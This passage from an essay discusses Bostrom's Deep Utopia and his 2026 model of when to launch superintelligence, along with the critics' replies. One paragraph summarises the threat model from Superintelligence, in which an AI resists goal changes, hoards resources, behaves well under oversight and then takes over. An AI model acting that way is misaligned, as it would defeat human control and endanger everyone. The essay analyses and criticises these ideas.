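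Hammerton also complains that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. One plausible theory is enough to show that life in a solved world might be meaningful, but to show that it would be, Bostrom needs a reason to prefer his theory to Metz's. He doesn't give one. In the book, a dean cuts off his last lecture before he can say what the meaning of life is.

Hammerton is less persuasive when he says that many readers may not see why the loss of purpose in a solved world deserves so much attention. Bostrom compares his thought experiment to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions so that physicists can study what matter is made of. In the wedding example, a good speech entertains the guests and also expresses a friendship. If we imagine a machine that could entertain them better, we can see how much the couple value the friend's own effort. Hammerton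 is right, though, that Bostrom should have returned to this idea and said what each discussion taught us about our values.

### Could anyone write a story about it?

Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom includes several stories in the book but sets none of them in utopia. He thinks a story set there would be a fair test of whether the parts of Bostrom's vision fit together. After finishing the book, he could imagine utopia's sports, communities and rituals, but wasn't sure he could write about people there whose lives would look happy and meaningful to us.

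Bostrom might reply, in line with what he told Bullas, that stories usually need trouble, so a good life could make a dull story. But Alexander is asking to see people living in a way that outsiders could recognise as good, not for an exciting plot. Chace cites Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) as proof that Bostrom can write vividly about utopia, but the lines Chace quotes describe how wonderful it feels, not what anyone does there.

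Alexander suggests that people could alternate between bliss and struggle, perhaps by spending a century as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of utopia. Napoleon's purposes would seem natural to them during the simulation, but they would have chosen to forget utopia so that they could have those purposes, much as A made his pledge in order to give B something to do.

Bostrom writes, in a line Cuthbertson quotes, that we should look for the best trajectory instead of the best state. His five goods don't yet amount to a trajectory, so Alexander's complaint still applies. Bostrom explains why each good would be worth having, but not how a person might combine them over a year, let alone a thousand years.

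## How does Deep Utopia fit with the warnings in Superintelligence?

Bostrom (2003) had already made the main argument of *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful because it would out-think people and could develop technologies they lacked. Its designers would therefore have to give it human-friendly motivations at the start. *Superintelligence* explains why they might fail. A system can be very intelligent and still have a goal as trivial as making paperclips. Almost any goal gives it reasons to keep running, to stop people from changing the goal, and to gather resources. It might behave well while people could still switch it off, and take over once they couldn't. It could do this without hating anyone, because people would be using land, energy and materials that it could use to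 make paperclips.

*Deep Utopia* assumes that people have avoided this. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book "brackets" three problems to reach the question "What then?" The first is alignment, which he considers a technical problem for people good at mathematics and computer science.

The second is governance. People could use a perfectly aligned AI system to wage war or oppress others, as they have used other powerful technologies. Bostrom doesn't expect a clever answer, and thinks many people will have to work continuously to make the world more cooperative. Governance also affects alignment, since governments may need to ensure that developers solve the technical problem in time and then use the solution.

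The third problem is the ethics of digital minds. Researchers would have to work out which AI systems can be harmed or benefited, and societies would then have to treat those systems accordingly. This is hard to separate from the book's subject, because if the machines that do the work in a solved world could suffer, human leisure might depend on something like slavery.

Bostrom wants people to ask "What then?" now because whoever has to choose a future later might otherwise fall back on a ready-made opinion or be swayed by a passing mood. This is a good reason to start early if the first choices are hard to reverse. If they are easy to reverse, the question could wait, since people who had solved all three problems would have plenty of time to think and much better advisers.

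### Has Bostrom changed sides?

Wright (2024), in *Life in an AI Utopia*, asked whether Bostrom had "flipped on AI doom", a natural question because Bostrom was a famous pessimist who had just published a book about utopia. In his conversation with Greenberg, released the next month, Bostrom said that *Superintelligence* had "held up really well" and that he hadn't changed his mind in broad outline.

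He was surprised, though, by how human-like AI had become. People could get better answers from a language model by giving it a pep talk, such as telling it that their job depended on the result. He said this would have seemed a bit ridiculous ten or twenty years earlier. Such a system doesn't much resemble the single-minded paperclip maker, but that is only mildly reassuring, since plenty of humans want power too.

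Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* (2025) calls Bostrom a "fretful optimist" and quotes him saying "the goal is full unemployment". His optimism was already present in *Superintelligence*, which ends with the hope of a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The same sentence calls the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)".

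An impersonal perspective counts everyone who might ever live, and far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Bostrom argued in another paper in 2003 that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because extinction would prevent all those future lives. In 2026 he returned to the question of timing, counting only people who already exist, and reached a very different answer.

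### How much risk would be worth taking?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers, "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

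He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

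People could also wait while researchers made AI safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting for the first year cuts the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes. Later years bring smaller gains, because a tenth of a smaller risk is less. By Bostrom's formula, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

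(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19 per cent.

Here 0.025 and 0.0007 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and 0.105 is the continuous rate of safety progress. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. By then about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died, and the rest would face nearly a one-in-five chance of being killed by the launch. Even so, remaining life expectancy at the start would be about 910 years under this plan, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 40 for no launch.

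Bostrom then adds other assumptions. People may care less about distant years, life after the launch may be better than life now, and each extra year may matter less to someone who already expects many. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each row after the first keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 0.1% a year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
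|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 142.3 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also matter less and less | 1.9 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

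Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. The table supports this if safety research is going well. If it is going slowly, a 3 per cent discount rate can change the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 142 years, and assuming that life after launch would be twice as good can change it back to launching immediately.

*Deep Utopia* is relevant to the risk calculation because the best time to launch depends on how good life would be afterwards. With a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth each year, the best wait is 11.3 years if life after the launch is as good as life now, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. If it were only half as good, by the same calculation it would be best never to launch, even at no risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, suggests that *Deep Utopia* was, in retrospect, a hint of where Bostrom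 was heading. Bostrom doesn't urge haste in the book, but a person who found its utopia empty would have much less reason to risk death to get there.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as researchers use up the easier ideas. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system is ready. In some, it is also better to reach that point sooner than people otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

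He also says that developers who don't know how dangerous their system is shouldn't fix a launch date in advance. They should launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests, and wait if it keeps failing. The tests he models can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

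The second half of the slogan may be hard to put into practice. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of Joe Rogan's July 2026 interview with Bostrom, Bostrom said that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under commercial and national pressure. In the paper he is fairly favourable to a pause by a leading developer, which could use up its lead taking extra precautions, but he puts the current lead at only "a small number of months".

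The case for hurrying at the beginning is weaker if nobody can pause at the end, because developers would reach the dangerous stage early and launch without the testing period that was supposed to make the hurry worthwhile. Bostrom is more concerned that a pause might come too early, move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or require oppressive enforcement. These worries are reasonable, but an unprepared launch would still be just as dangerous.

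### Objections to the 2026 paper

Many critics object to whose interests Bostrom counts and how he counts them. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

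Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. The first point is fair, but hardly anyone wants humanity to end, so there is little to offset the wish for it to survive, and including that wish could only lengthen the delay.

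To estimate by how much, one commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. This fairly small concern for the future makes a large difference to the result. In the example above, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, it would allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6.

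Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an idea he had explained to Greenberg. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines giving each theory delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, then does what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. Another commenter joked that one faction had taken over Bostrom's parliament.

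Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had been just as one-sided in the other direction, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without adopting it. This is a good defence of writing the paper, and it largely answers the question of whether he has changed sides. Häggström, who is dismayed by the paper, agrees that Bostrom still considers extinction from AI a serious possibility. But Bostrom has changed the moral perspective he chooses to write from, and this changes the practical message readers are likely to take away.

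Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in support of developing AI faster, even though Bostrom says that it doesn't by itself imply any policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). His summary does mention that a pause near the end of development might make sense.

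Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that the analysis could inform the decision whoever made it, and that the people who decide probably won't have much legitimacy. That may be realistic, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient decides for herself, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused.

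Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter observed that the model would then approve of killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since this would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off, but argues that this mostly favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose by gambling and less time to wait.

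Survivors might also be worse off than the dead. One commenter argued that powerful people could align AI with their own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that the powerful would have no economic use for servants once machines worked better, and the first answered that some people enjoy dominating others. Bostrom set this governance problem aside in *Deep Utopia*, which was reasonable for a book about what a good future would contain, but it matters a great deal to a decision about when to launch.

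### Should anyone build superintelligence at all?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued on its podcast in March 2025 and May 2026 that people should build AI as tools under human control, not as a replacement for themselves. He and Bostrom both take the danger seriously, and a pause could appeal to either of them, but they disagree about what should come after it. Bostrom sees a pause as a way to reach superintelligence more safely, and one failure he warns about is a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban. If the aim is to keep AI as a tool, however, never building superintelligence could be a success.

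Bostrom and Aguirre also differ about how much of human life people should hope to keep. Bostrom wants a future in which nobody has to work, and he told Greenberg that it would be "a little bit of a letdown" if humans stayed exactly as they are and kept doing the same things for millions of years. Aguirre wants people to stay in charge, so they would still have at least one important job.

Part of the dispute is about whether AI tools could slow ageing without becoming superintelligent. If they could, people alive today would have less to gain from taking the risk. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because fewer people would die in those 50 years than now die in ten. But he notes that progress on ageing has been slow, and that new treatments need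 long trials before they reach most of the world.

Good enough medicine could therefore bring the two men closer on timing, but it wouldn't end their disagreement. Bostrom writes that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch superintelligence eventually, provided AI kept getting safer, people preferred good things sooner, and life afterwards would be significantly better than life now. Aguirre could accept all of Bostrom's life expectancy figures and still deny that a life in which machines had replaced us would be better.
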